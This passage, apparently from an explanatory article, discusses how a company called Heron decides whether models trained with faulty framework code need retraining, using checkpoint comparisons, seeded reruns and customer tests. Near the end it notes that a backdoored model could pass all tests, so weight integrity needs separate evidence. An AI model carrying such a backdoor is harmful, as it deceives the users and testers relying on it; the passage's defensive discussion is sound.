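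When a fault occurs during fine-tuning, the base model is a clean checkpoint. Anyone whose fine-tuning run had the gradient accumulation error could keep the base model and repeat only the fine-tuning, which usually takes a small fraction of the compute used for the original training. This is another reason to keep the fine-tuning data and scripts, particularly if somebody else made the base model.

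### When to leave a model alone

Heron can clear some models without testing them, because their records show that the faulty code didn't run or couldn't have changed the result. For example, a run that processed each batch whole on one GPU can't have had the gradient accumulation error. But Chaudhuri and colleagues warn that it is often impossible to prove whether a program executes a particular piece of faulty code, so engineers have to rely on good logs.

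Some faults are easy to detect from a model's checkpoints. To look for Simon's fault, Heron could compare the first and last checkpoints to see whether any layer had stayed exactly the same. It should also look for layers that had only shrunk by a constant factor, because some versions of Adam pull the weights towards zero in a separate operation, which still worked on Apple GPUs. The comparison takes minutes. If every layer had changed in the normal way, this fault would be no reason to retrain.

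To find out whether a slight change in the weights caused by a fault matters, Heron could run the same short fine-tuning job with the faulty and corrected versions of the framework, then repeat the corrected run with different random seeds. If the faulty model's scores fall within the range of the corrected ones, the fault probably did no practical harm. The tests should cover whatever the fault was most likely to damage. The gradient accumulation error gave too little weight to tokens in long pieces, so the hospital should test a fine-tuned model on long notes as well as short ones.

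Retraining would also mean more testing for Heron's customers. The hospital chose its model after testing it on its own patients' notes, so those tests already reflected any effect of the arithmetic fault. A retrained model might be slightly better, but the hospital would have to repeat the tests. If the current model works well, Heron could reasonably keep it and use the corrected library for the next one.

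The same argument doesn't apply to malicious code, because a model could pass all the hospital's tests and still contain a backdoor. Heron therefore needs evidence that nobody altered the weights.

Whatever Heron decides, it should sign a short statement tied to the model's digest that names the fault, the test and the result. Otherwise the next engineer who runs the query will get the same list and have to investigate the same models again.
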